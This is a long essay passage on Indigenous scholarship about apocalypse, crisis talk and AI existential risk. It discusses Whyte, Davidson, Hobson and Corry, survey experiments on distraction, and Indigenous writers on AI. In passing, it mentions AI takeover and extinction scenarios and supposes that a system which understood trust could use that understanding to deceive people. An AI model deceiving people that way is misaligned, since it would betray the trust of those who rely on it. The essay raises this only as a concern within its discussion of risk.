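Strictly speaking, a people's world has not completely ended if they are still resisting. The claim that apocalypse has already happened makes more sense if a world can end in part, and if a people can sometimes recover some of what they lost.

| What ended | Example | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the people | Maya deaths after the conquest | The population is growing again, but the dead are still dead |
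| Self-government | The end of the Menominee tribe's legal existence in 1961 | Congress restored the tribe in 1973 |
| Relations with a place | Dams kept sturgeon from the Menominee | The Menominee run a programme to restore sturgeon |
| The use of an idea | Counting coups on the Crow reservation | Crow people have found a new use for it |

Whyte gives a reason not to judge a world's survival by its customs alone. He thinks his ancestors would care more about the state of women's leadership, of trust and consent, and of relations with animals and plants than about whether their descendants perform each tradition exactly as before. New practices can sometimes serve these ends as well as old ones. The Menominee's ancestors had never run a sawmill, but in the 1850s the Menominee set up a sustainable timber business on their small reservation, which gave them an income and a place for ceremonies.

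On this view, a world can end even if its language survives, because the speakers may have lost their land and any say over their lives. The language still gives them something to rebuild with.

### Whether every conquest counts

The end of a world must involve more than the loss of self-government, or nearly every defeated country would have been through an apocalypse. Dreyfus thinks that Athens after its defeat by Sparta and the American South after the Civil War did not go through one. Both lost institutions they prized and suffered badly, but neither faced the complete loss of meaning that Lear describes. Similarly, as The Point's editors observe, the Crow had ideas with which to understand defeat by the Sioux, but none that prepared them for what happened with the whites.

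Taylor thinks that economic change can cause a milder version of the same loss, and gives mining villages in Wales and West Virginia as examples. The loss is greater when more of a people's life depends on what disappears. He asks the reader to imagine a violinist after classical concerts have disappeared. It would be a hard blow, but she could still do well as a wife, a churchgoer or an activist. A Crow warrior had fewer alternatives, because even being a father largely meant passing on the skills of war.

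Some authors use the idea more broadly. Krenak says that modernisation tore people away from the countryside and the forest and threw them into slums, which also happened to many people who are not Indigenous. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro even suggest that Europeans were among the first to suffer an invasion of this kind. But if every people has lost a world, we learn little about colonisation in particular from saying that a world has ended. The claim is most convincing where outsiders forced several of the four losses on a people within a few generations, as happened to the Potawatomi.

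Whether a world has ended also depends on whose world is meant, since a ruler's fall may be a relief to his subjects. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro remark in a footnote that the fall of the Maya cities may have been only the collapse of a state, after which the peoples it had ruled regained their independence.

### Past, present or still to come

Gross and Dillon generally place the apocalypse in the past, while Whyte thinks the crisis is still going on. He cites the literary scholar Conrad Scott, who found that Indigenous literature tends to describe an ongoing crisis rather than a coming one. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro date the first sign of the end to 12 October 1492, but they also call the end a "fractal" event, after the mathematical patterns that repeat at every scale. They see the same ending in the murder of one Indigenous leader, the seizure of a forest and the warming of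 the planet.

These descriptions can all be correct, because the four losses end at different times. The first epidemics in Mexico ended centuries ago, but many peoples still lack control of their land. "Post-apocalyptic" doesn't fit the Yanomami very well, since gold miners were still overrunning their territory when Krenak gave his lectures.

Kopenawa also fears an apocalypse to come. According to The Ecologist's *The Falling Sky*, Yanomami tradition holds that the sky fell at the beginning of time and will fall again once the last shaman has died and nobody is left to hold it up. Latin America Bureau's *Brazilian shaman warns of the falling sky* quotes Kopenawa's warning that miners may bring this about by digging out the sky's roots. This would kill all human beings, including white people. As Resurgence's *Dreaming the Forest* puts it, "there is only one sky", so the shamans protect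 everybody.

### How literally to take the word

Kopenawa means his warning literally. Gross also claims as fact that particular ways of life ended, and historians can check this once they know what he means by a "world".

Whyte calls his essay speculative. He uses an imagined conversation with ancestors as a thought experiment to help people decide what to do now, and says it need not meet "some ideal of causal accuracy". Cutcha Risling Baldy, a Hupa, Yurok and Karuk scholar whom Whyte cites, compares the colonial history of her people to the zombie series *The Walking Dead*.

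Krenak chose his title almost as a joke. A university called while he was busy in his yard to ask for the title of his talk on sustainable development, and he said the first thing that came to mind. Three months later he found the hall full of students who wanted to know how to postpone the end of the world, and he told his friends that he wanted to know too.

Evidence for the factual claim that a world has ended has to come from the history of deaths, removals and broken governments. The thought experiments and stories can't add to that evidence, but they can show an outsider why people who lived through those events, or inherited their results, find "hardship" or "decline" too weak.

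### Survivors or remnants

Saying that a people's world has ended may lead others to see its living members as mere remnants. This is a serious worry because the false report of their extinction harmed Aboriginal Tasmanians. Taylor, who clearly sympathises with the Crow, writes that many of them survive "but their culture is gone". Whyte complains that even allies place Indigenous peoples in the past, citing, for example, a scholar who praises them for living in harmony with nature "as all our ancestors once did".

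Indigenous authors generally tell the story of apocalypse as one about the people who are still here. In âpihtawikosisân's *This Place*, the Métis writer Chelsea Vowel says that Indigenous peoples have been living in a post-apocalyptic world since contact, and asks why a book about life after the apocalypse should end with another one. Carnes's *Introduction* quotes a similar thought about Indigenous futurisms, that every imagined moment already contains "our presence, not our absence".

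The Crow have themselves given Taylor an answer. When Lear first spoke at their tribal college, the elders didn't know whether the Crow would still exist in fifty years, and they wanted to talk about how his own people, the Jews, had avoided extinction. Later, Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, after a year of struggle over who would decide what. At the celebration a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear took this as a sign that the old idea of counting coups had been revived, with a new use that Plenty Coups could not have foreseen.

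Krenak still sees a risk in the word. In Mongabay's *It's not the end, we have several possible futures* (2024), he told an interviewer that he did not want to encourage apocalyptic feeling "as if it were a declaration of surrender". He also did not want to offer "placebo hope", because he expects things to get worse for a while. In his lectures, he says he suspects that some people preach the end of the world to make others give up on their dreams, and his answer is to keep telling one more story. When someone asked him in 2018 how Indigenous Brazilians would cope with the country's new political situation, he said that they had been resisting for five hundred years and that he was worried about the whites.

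## Why some Indigenous scholars distrust talk of an unprecedented crisis

Krenak fears that talk of the end makes people give up. Whyte (2020), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*, worries instead that people who believe disaster is close may rush into action and feel entitled to do things they would normally think wrong. He makes this argument about climate change but thinks it might apply to other crises too.

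### New, and too urgent to argue about

"Crisis epistemology" is Whyte's term for a way of knowing the world in which the present seems new. It starts with a belief, true or false, that a crisis is happening. People then assume that the crisis is unprecedented and that the past therefore has few usable lessons. They also assume that it is urgent, that they must act quickly, and that any harm they cause is unfortunate but acceptable.

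These two assumptions support each other. People who believe that nothing like this has happened before have no reason to ask who was harmed in the last emergency, and if they also believe that time is running out, they will think they can't wait for the people in their way to agree.

Whyte's main example of false novelty is the resettlement of Indigenous communities whose coasts are washing away in the Arctic, the Pacific Northwest and the Gulf of Mexico. Journalists, scientists and politicians have described this as a first for the United States. Whyte answers that the country has been resettling Indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century, so the people harmed already know a good deal about how such schemes go wrong. Both descriptions can be true, since coastal erosion may be a new reason to move a village even though the government has long moved Indigenous communities on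 its own terms. But anyone who focuses only on what is new will miss the lessons of earlier resettlements.

Whyte accepts some uses of the word "unprecedented". In his 2018 essay, he approves of the literary scholar Janet Fiskio, who applies it to climate change but also criticises apocalyptic stories about it.

On urgency, Whyte quotes Jonathan Logan of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, who said in 2020: "We don't have time to argue about social justice." Whyte asks what better future a forest conservation project brings to a people it has driven off their land. In *Time as Kinship* (2021), he compares such urgency to watching a ticking clock. In his account, people who feel in peril look for the fastest remedy and lose sight of what they owe to those it may harm.

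Warnings about AI often contain both assumptions. Bostrom writes of threats that nobody has a track record of surviving, and Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years.

### What people have done in the name of a crisis

Whyte gives historical examples of several kinds of emergency. In the nineteenth century, intensive farming had exhausted soils in Europe and North America, and the best available fertiliser was guano, the droppings of seabirds. Traders forced Chinese labourers to dig it in terrible conditions on islands off South America, and wrecked the islands' ecosystems. In 1856 Congress allowed Americans to seize any guano island that no other government lawfully held. Missionaries and teachers broke up Native American families to save the children's souls from what they believed was a spiritual catastrophe.

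During the Cold War, the United States built dams that flooded Seneca and Lakota land, arguing that it needed power and irrigation to withstand the Soviet Union. Another dam, at The Dalles in Oregon, submerged the great Indigenous fishery at Celilo Falls in the 1950s. A senator offered "our Indian friends" a heartfelt salute for their donation to the national effort, which he acknowledged was the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew".

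In some of these cases the problem was real. The Meriam Report, a government-commissioned study, declared an emergency over Native American poverty in 1928. The Indian Reorganization Act followed in 1934 and gave many tribes governments modelled on American corporations. These governments could lease land and make deals with mining companies. Whyte grants that the policy recognised some self-government that earlier policies had denied, and that its main author, John Collier, is hard to judge. But the policy also undermined older forms of government and left some tribes dependent on extractive industries. Whyte connects the episode with an Anishinaabe story in which the people must decide whether newcomers are showing them the face of kinship or the face of death, when one can be mistaken for the other.

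The climate examples are more recent. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus on Mount Elgon to offset Dutch power companies' emissions. Victoria Tauli-Corpuz, who is Kankanaey Igorot, and Aqqaluk Lynge, a Greenlandic Inuk, report that the authority violently expelled the Benet people from the new national park and that rangers killed more than fifty people in 2004. In British Columbia, power from the Site C dam will crowd out renewable energy projects that some First Nations had been building for themselves.

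Whyte chose cases that went badly and doesn't compare them with cases where an emergency brought people help. It is also unclear how much of the harm was caused by talk of crisis. Guano traders wanted money and might have treated their workers just as brutally if nobody had been worried about soil. So the examples can't show how often emergencies lead to injustice, but they do support his more modest claim that the two assumptions "can easily be abused", even by people who would say they meant well.

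### Spiralling time

The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both ancestor and descendant. In his 2018 essay, Whyte bases his idea of spiralling time on this word. In spiralling time, people live alongside their past and future relatives. Everyone is born a descendant and becomes an ancestor. Stories set in spiralling time may run in cycles, go backwards or resemble dreams.

Whyte's imagined conversation takes place in spiralling time and includes both ancestors and descendants. People ask how they can return their ancestors' gifts and become good ancestors themselves, then imagine what their ancestors and descendants would say about the choice they face. Whyte suggests that the Menominee may have reasoned like this when they negotiated with the United States over their sawmill. They seem to have looked beyond income and foreseen that their descendants would also want the forest for its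 spiritual value.

Whyte does not idealize the imagined relatives. He says that his own community has been violent in the past, and asks whether descendants would really want the present generation to hide its ancestors' errors.

People who hold these views can still pay attention to forecasts. Whyte writes that spiralling time has a kind of forward motion and "does not foreclose linear, future thinking". He cites the Ojibwe and Dakota scholar Scott Lyons on the story of the Anishinaabe migration to the Great Lakes, in which the travellers always had a destination in view, although it kept changing. Someone who thinks this way could take a warning about AI seriously, but would also want to know what earlier generations learned from similar promises and dangers, and whether later generations would be ashamed of how the danger was averted.

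Longtermists also care about future people, but they mostly consider how many there will be. The people in Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives are anonymous, and all they ask of people today is to be allowed to exist. The descendants Whyte describes are relatives who will have opinions about how their ancestors behaved.

### Acting together without panic

Whyte calls his alternative an "epistemology of coordination". He treats change as normal and judges a society's readiness by its kinship, meaning the relationships of care, consent and reciprocity that let people act together.

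He gives an example from the mid-twentieth century, when the United States moved many Native families to large cities, which was a real crisis for them. Susan Lobo, a researcher he quotes, describes "urban clan mothers" whose homes offered newcomers food, a bed, healing and ceremonies, and kept them in touch with their homelands. The Seneca scholar Mishuana Goeman argues that the officials behind relocation failed to understand how readily Native people would form ties outside their own nations.

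Such bonds take a long time to build, and Whyte acknowledges that they don't always heal. Mary Arquette, a Haudenosaunee writer, recalls that her people killed far too many beavers during the colonial fur trade and says that some wonder whether their communities will ever recover. Whyte says the world badly needs coordination, but he doesn't present it as an ultimate solution. Coordination is also easier to imagine among neighbours than among, say, two rival governments and a dozen AI companies, and he gives no example on that scale.

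### Apocalypse from below and from above

Many people who say that colonisation was an apocalypse themselves use the language of catastrophe for political ends. In *The Apocalypse from Below* (2024), Joe Davidson tries to explain why it is acceptable for them to do so but not for others. Davidson, a political theorist at the University of Warwick, does not write as an Indigenous scholar, though he draws on Whyte.

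Davidson accepts that talk of the end of the world is dangerous. Colonisers and Nazis used the promise of a perfect world after the destruction to justify mass killing. Fear of a disaster followed by nothing good can make people passive, or persuade them to accept surveillance and military intervention. He compares apocalyptic politics to war, which is always dangerous but sometimes defensible, and borrows three tests from just war theory, judging a movement by what it wants, how it behaves and what gave rise to it.

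Other theorists had focused on how speakers behave. Alison McQueen defends those who ask an audience to imagine the end of the world in order to prevent it, and Ben Jones wants prophets of a better world to be humble about what they can know. Davidson also considers the speakers' position in society. He argues that when the ordinary working of a society keeps a group down, reform can do little to help, so imagining the end of that society helps the group understand its situation and see a way out. His example is Black Americans who drew on visions of the last days, as Nat Turner did when he led a slave revolt in 1831. He also quotes the Lakota historian Nick Estes, who says that "Indigenous people are post-apocalyptic."

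Davidson argues that when powerful groups speak of apocalypse, they make their own choices look like necessities, even though they can already change things by ordinary means. Colonisers claimed they had to dispossess Indigenous peoples, when they could have decided not to. His present-day examples include Silicon Valley billionaires who say the only way to survive dangers such as misaligned AI is to escape to bunkers or space colonies. In an earlier article, *Extinctiopolitics* (2022), he noted that Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn had given large sums to institutions that study existential risk.

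He finds environmentalists harder to criticize because he shares their aims, but he still thinks that white campaigners in rich countries speak from a position of privilege when they warn of climate collapse on behalf of all humanity. Governments can choose between very different climate policies without waiting for society to fall, and an apocalyptic warning can hide those choices.

### Which side AI warnings come from

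The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 extinction statement count as "above" on any reading of Davidson. Such executives often say that a less careful rival would go ahead if they stopped. That may be true, but in saying it, some of the most powerful people in the world describe their own decision as something that is happening to them.

Dissenting staff have much less power than their employers, but Coxon and Hubinger are specialists in a rich industry, and Coxon's posts reached a huge audience. Neither faces oppression in Davidson's sense of barriers built into the normal life of a society, so by his test their warnings also come from above.

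Davidson's test would class Coxon's warning as apocalypse from above, but his reasons for the test count in the warning's favor. He objects to apocalypse from above because it conceals what the powerful could do differently. Coxon accused two named companies of gambling, which implies that they had a choice.

Among outside campaigners, a well-funded American nonprofit resembles the environmentalists in Davidson's hard case. Ordinary people have almost no say over AI companies and might think this puts them below. But Davidson warns against confusing claims of oppression with actual oppression, as he says far-right movements do. A people that has already lost its land and government to outsiders would have a stronger case that AI threatens to repeat the experience.

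More basically, the test can't settle whether the end of the world is coming, because it concerns when people may defensibly speak of it. If an AI system were about to kill everybody, a billionaire who said so would be right.

### A licence for exceptional power

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) focus on what the warning allows governments to do rather than on who gives it. Tom Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so this criticism comes partly from inside the field. They are responding to Nathan Sears, who proposed in 2020 that governments adopt "existential security", the protection of humanity from threats to its survival, as a policy goal.

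Sears relied on securitisation theory, which holds that when a speaker convinces an audience that something precious faces an existential threat, measures that would normally be unacceptable become legitimate. Usually, the thing under threat has been a state. Sears replaced the state with humanity and assumed that the logic would stay the same. Hobson and Corry doubt that it transfers so neatly. They fear that the habits of national security will carry over, and that a "global security elite" will act within the existing international hierarchy while claiming to speak for everyone.

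They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is close and has an identifiable cause, while a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm one day. There are always more risks, so an emergency declared against all of them need never end. Their strongest example is Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world", which is about what it would take to survive if some future invention made it easy to destroy civilisation. They say this thinking leads to surveillance of the whole planet and "pre-emptive global micro-policing". Bostrom's argument applies only if such an invention appears, but nobody could be sure in advance that it would not.

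In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp similarly urged existential risk researchers to account for the dangers of exceptional actions taken to prevent catastrophe. In the 2024 version, they added that the field's dominant approach suits elites who are contributing to the risk.

Emergency talk can also loosen the rules for companies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes "AI exceptionalism", the treatment of AI as so novel that ordinary legal duties should not fully apply. The paper argues that the prospect of catastrophe then serves to justify faster investment in supposedly safer systems. A company could use the same fear to raise money and avoid responsibility.

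Hobson and Corry make much of their case through questions, and they allow that existential security might bring necessary collective action. They don't describe a policy of this kind that has already hurt anyone, but the dams Whyte discusses come close to being an example. The Cold War carried a real danger of nuclear destruction, and the United States used that danger to justify flooding the land of peoples who had little power to refuse.

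### Whether future catastrophe distracts from present harm

Critics often make the related charge that warnings of extinction from AI draw attention away from harm AI is doing now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this charge on the public. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey platform, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses beforehand.

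Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be.

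The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change compared with the control group.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
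| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would be significant (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative figure fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not reappear in the third study. Of the positive figures, only the +0.18 remained significant after the same correction. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, than existential ones.

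This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harm, at least during a short survey. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and presents the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Gilardi is milder in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

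The experiments measured opinions, and a person can rate two dangers highly at once. But a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk shape what governments fund and regulate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show whether institutions get distracted. Measuring that would require records of budgets, hearings and hiring over several years.

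Hoes and Gilardi also report no separate results for Indigenous participants. Both countries they studied are rich, and their list of immediate harms does not include loss of land or water. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side of the usual debate captures what AI may do to the global South. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention, but objects to ranking them first, and says wealthy advocates drive investment "with colonial injustices as collaterals".

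Arguments can address some of what the surveys leave open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to the complaint that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear. It concedes that warnings can distract if they are very abstract, deal only with future systems and openly play down current harms.

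Whyte's main objection is that people knowingly accept harm to Indigenous peoples when they think an emergency justifies it, and even a perfect study of distraction would not address that. The senator who thanked the fishing peoples of Celilo Falls knew about their loss and thought the emergency justified it.

### When the emergency is real

One objection to Whyte is that some emergencies are real, and delay can hurt the people he wants to protect. The Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier, whom he quotes at the start of his 2018 essay, calls climate change "yet another rapid assault on our way of life" and says it arrived while Inuit were still coming to terms with earlier ones. Every year of inaction makes this assault worse. *A Race Against the Clock* explains that climate movements demand action "now" because official plans rely on distant promises and deadlines that keep moving. People who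 have waited decades for governments to act can call for urgency as a way of demanding justice.

Whyte agrees with much of this. In *Too late for indigenous climate justice* (2020), he writes that people in the Indigenous climate justice movement "agree resolutely on the urgency of action". But he argues that acting both quickly and justly takes trust, consent and reciprocity between Indigenous peoples and other societies, which take a long time to build or repair. He thinks these relationships passed a tipping point before the climate did. Repairing them may now be too slow to prevent some climate damage.

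That is an honest account of the problem, but it leaves open what to do when there isn't time for both. If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, a government that waited to repair every relationship before acting on AI could lose the people it meant to consult. A real emergency can justify acting before everyone has agreed, but it doesn't justify placing the burden on whoever is easiest to override or leaving them uncompensated afterwards.

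How well these examples apply to AI also depends on what the urgent action is. The dams, the guano trade and the Mount Elgon plantation all took land or labour from people who had not agreed to give it. Delaying the training of a more powerful AI system takes neither, although enforcing the delay worldwide might require some of the surveillance that Hobson and Corry fear. Whyte's history is a much more direct warning to a company or government that says the danger is so great that it must build faster, and that needs somebody's land, water or electricity to do so.

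## What Indigenous writers have said about AI catastrophe

Only a few Indigenous authors seem to have written about AI ending the world, and several of them give it just a sentence or two. They disagree about whether the danger is real, how new it is and who would be to blame.

### A small literature

In a typical example, Tamika Worrell, who teaches Critical Indigenous Studies at Macquarie University in Sydney, notes in *AI affects everyone* (2024) that "some people believe" AI could lead to human extinction, then moves on to risks that she thinks people understand less well. Image generators imitate Aboriginal art without the stories it carries, and chatbots confuse Indigenous peoples from different parts of the world. In Australia's 2023 referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament, "no" campaigners used AI-generated pictures of Indigenous people.

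Most Indigenous writing on AI is about data, language, land and surveillance. Much of it calls for Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. Prehn, Carlson and colleagues, who come from several Aboriginal nations, warn that without it AI may end up "automating colonial logics". In January 2025, more than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers, practitioners, community members and allies met in Sydney to discuss the future of AI. Data sovereignty is one of the four keywords of their *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (2025). Russ-Smith and Lazarus write in *AI for life* (2024) that AI is speeding up climate change and harming Country, which in Aboriginal English means the land, waters and living things to which a people belongs.

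The Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga asks in the Stanford Humanities Center's *AI* whether AI is "the new colonizer", a question first asked by another Māori scholar, Rangi Matamua. At least half of the world's languages may die out this century, and Whaanga fears that AI will speed up the loss by making cultures more alike. Whaanga argues that when a people loses its language, it loses its history, its identity and finally its power.

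None of this would be an AI catastrophe in the sense used here, but a people could lose its world in the way Whaanga describes. The literature looks small partly because AI researchers define catastrophe in a way that leaves out such a loss. More writing would count if the definition included the end of one people's world, although a stolen design or a chatbot's mistake is far less serious than that.

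### Whether the danger is real

Of these authors, Nina Sangma accepts the extinction warnings most openly. She belongs to the Garo people of north-east India and Bangladesh and works for the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, a rights organisation. In her essay *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples’ Realities*, she mentions a statement on existential threats that hundreds of experts had signed the year before, probably the one from May 2023, and calls their fears "well founded". She ends by warning that "we will soon be outsmarted out of existence by AI" unless people are vigilant.

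Most of Sangma's evidence is about how governments and companies use technology. Officials have used the spyware Pegasus against journalists. In Manipur, in north-east India, the authorities have used drones and facial recognition during ethnic violence. Sangma asks whom such systems will mark as suspicious, given that Indian forces killed 17 Adivasis (members of India's Indigenous peoples) in 2012 after falsely accusing them of being Maoists. These are good reasons to fear a state that has AI, but they don't show that a machine could outsmart everyone.

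Sangma also doubts that AI can think critically, because Facebook's automated moderators once took down a picture without understanding why Sangma had posted it. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the fear of being outsmarted. But an old content filter is weak evidence of what later systems can do, so the doubt is less well founded than the fear.

Whaanga also wrote *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) with Jason Edward Lewis, who is Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan, and Ceyda Yolgörmez, a researcher at Concordia University in Montreal. The paper argues that AI is dangerous because its makers have too narrow an idea of intelligence. Its main example is a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who count an agent as more intelligent the better it can reach its goals in many different settings. This definition makes intelligence a property of a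 single agent. It leaves out the agent's community, culture and land, which determine what goals are worth having.

They also object to where the definition came from. Legg and Hutter drew on a statement about intelligence that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in *The Wall Street Journal* in 1994. The statement also ranked racial groups by their average IQ. Gottfredson had asked 131 researchers to sign it, and 52 did. According to Lewis and colleagues, twenty of the signatories had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main backer of research meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior. Colonisers long used supposed differences in intelligence to justify destroying other peoples, so this history matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the field. But the history can't show whether a machine that fits the definition would be safe. Legg and Hutter also considered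 many other definitions, and theirs does not mention race.

Lewis and colleagues predict that AI built on this idea will entrench inequality, make state surveillance impossible to escape and "cement white supremacy" into the systems that run the world. They do not predict extinction. In their view, engineers who overlook trust, care and community build systems that are "incompetent, even dangerous" when dealing with real societies.

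Bostrom has nearly the opposite worry. His imaginary machine, which turns the solar system into a calculator, is extremely good at pursuing its goal and has no ties to anyone who might get in its way. It is highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but lacks what Lewis and colleagues think that definition leaves out. The two sides could therefore agree that the ability to achieve goals is not enough. But teaching a machine about trust and care would not necessarily make it safe, because a system that understood trust could use that understanding to deceive people.

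Two years earlier, Lewis had appeared on the podcast The Good Robot, in the episode transcribed as *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022). One of the hosts promised to explain why Western ways of building technology "might actually land us with Skynet", the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. In the transcript, Lewis never mentions Skynet or predicts a hostile machine. Lewis says machine learning has pushed out other approaches to AI and that relying on one narrow approach seems "just so dangerous". A person can be an intelligent member of Hawaiian society in ways that American society would not measure, and standard AI models can't handle that kind of complexity.

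Lewis also says this is "not a Luddite argument", because Indigenous people have survived by adapting to new technology and inventing their own. One knowledge keeper told Lewis that machine learning resembles having a vision, since both reveal patterns that people can't see in everyday life. He was excited that machines would see things he could not.

Kiki King (2026), in *AI is Anti-Indigenous, Emerging as the New Colonial Force*, is far more hostile. King wrote the paper in May 2026 for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, an Indigenous organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, and describes it in the subtitle as "an Indigenous perspective". King says that AI is not intelligent, does not learn and is "definitely" not conscious. King calls the word "intelligence" marketing and argues that "AI is actually people", citing the remote workers in the Philippines who help Waymo's driverless taxis and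 the workers in Kenya who watch footage from Meta's smart glasses. King reports that labelling one hour of footage for an AI system takes 800 hours of human work.

People do much of this work for little pay, and some of it requires them to look at violence and abuse. But hidden labour doesn't explain what models could do by the end of 2026. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so no hidden workforce could have supplied the solutions.

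Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what the systems can do and what they or their owners use those abilities for. This is true even if King refuses to call these abilities intelligence, and even though nobody has settled whether such systems are conscious.

King fears an environmental catastrophe from mining, pollution and the water and power that data centres use. Some of King's numbers can't be right. King writes that one large data centre can use more than 500 million gallons of water a day, which would be over 180 billion gallons a year, more than the 163.7 billion King gives for all data centres in the United States. Elsewhere the paper gives about 5 million gallons a day for a large centre, a hundredth as much, which fits King's comparison with a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people much better. That is still a lot of water to take from a dry place.

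### Whether it is new

In March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, Vox published B. L. Blanchard's essay *Native American histories show rebuilding is possible — and necessary — after catastrophe*. Blanchard is a lawyer, novelist and member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, an Anishinaabe nation in Michigan. She lists AI with climate change and nuclear war as the apocalypses people currently fear, and calls the fear understandable. But she writes that Native people already know something about living beyond such an event, because "the world as we knew it ended long ago" and then kept ending.

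Blanchard thinks people despair because they picture time as a straight line towards disaster. She prefers the medicine wheel, a circle in four colours that stands for the seasons, the directions and the stages of life in Anishinaabe and many other Native traditions. It can also stand for a cycle of creation, destruction and re-creation. In the Anishinaabe creation story, the Great Spirit makes the world and a flood destroys it. Sky Woman then falls from the sky with a handful of seeds and remakes the Earth on a turtle's back.

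Blanchard's family history follows the same pattern. More than a century ago, officials told Anishinaabe families in Michigan that they could stay on their land if they gave up communal farming and took separate plots of 160 acres. The government then sold the remaining land to settlers. Her family accepted, and her relatives still live there and fish the same lakes. Her father learned the Anishinaabe language only in his sixties. She writes that what people re-create is different from what they lost, but neither better nor worse.

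Blanchard complains that "doomerism" stops at the destruction and so excuses people from imagining what comes next. This is a fair criticism of someone who expects a collapse with survivors, but much less fair to Hubinger, who was estimating the chance that nobody would survive. Blanchard writes that "something new will always be rebuilt", but she also says that colonisation wiped out entire nations and languages, and those nations were not rebuilt.

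Near the end of the essay, she considers human extinction. She writes that people will be gone one day, and that there is some comfort in knowing how small a part of the universe they are. Few people who are worried about their children would find that comforting, and it fits poorly with the Anishinaabe teaching she describes, that people should weigh how a decision will affect the next seven generations. Her better answer is that colonialism was not inevitable and that people can avoid the disasters of the next 500 years too. On this point she agrees with those who warn about AI. Her account of rebuilding is more useful for a catastrophe that leaves people alive under systems they can't overrule than for extinction, since her people kept up their claim to govern themselves while a government tried to end it.

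The novelist Daniel H. Wilson, a Cherokee citizen with a doctorate in robotics, says in Science Friday's *Sci-fi thriller combines aliens, robots, and Cherokee culture* (2026) that aliens in invasion stories usually want land, water, slaves or control of people's bodies. He calls such stories "thinly veiled fear projections", in which aliens do to everyone what colonisers did to Indigenous people. Tyson Yunkaporta, of the Apalech Clan in northern Australia, makes a similar point in a passage from his book *Sand Talk* that appears in Kindred Media's *Tyson Yunkaporta*. He wonders why the physicist Stephen Hawking worried that superintelligent aliens might do to the world "what industrialized civilization has already done".

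Both were talking about aliens, but their point applies equally to stories about AI takeover. It explains why the descendants of colonisers might find such stories convincing. Their fear could still be justified, because stronger groups have often taken what they wanted from weaker ones. But the stories could mislead people about the details, since a machine might have no use for slaves.

Wilson also wrote *Robopocalypse*, a novel about a war between people and machines. An interviewer quoted by The World (2016) noticed that the Osage, a Native nation in Oklahoma, seem the best prepared for the war, and Wilson traced this to growing up in the Cherokee Nation. When the book was new, he told Lightspeed magazine, "I don't really think robots are going to kill anybody". By 2026 he was more pessimistic about technology in general, and he connected optimism with how much people trust companies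 and the government.

Wilson's later novel *Hole in the Sky* is about a Cherokee man who doesn't assume that the alien visitor has come to kill him. Wilson thinks that many Indigenous cultures are more at ease with the unknown, though he says in Scientific American's *Daniel H. Wilson on Finding a Native Take* that "there really is no such thing as a Native point of view". In an essay with Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota co-authors, Lewis likewise suggests that people could form relationships with machines, as many Indigenous peoples do with animals or stones. Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist and co-author of the essay, says that all stones can speak but only some will speak to you.

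People can be open to a new kind of mind without trusting it. Whyte's Anishinaabe story about newcomers shows how easily people can mistake the face of death for the face of kinship, and Krenak's man on the beach brought a plague without knowing it. Lewis stresses that relationships with non-human beings depend on protocol, meaning rules about who may speak to them and how, and on what a community remembers of earlier conversations, but nobody has such memories of a superintelligence.

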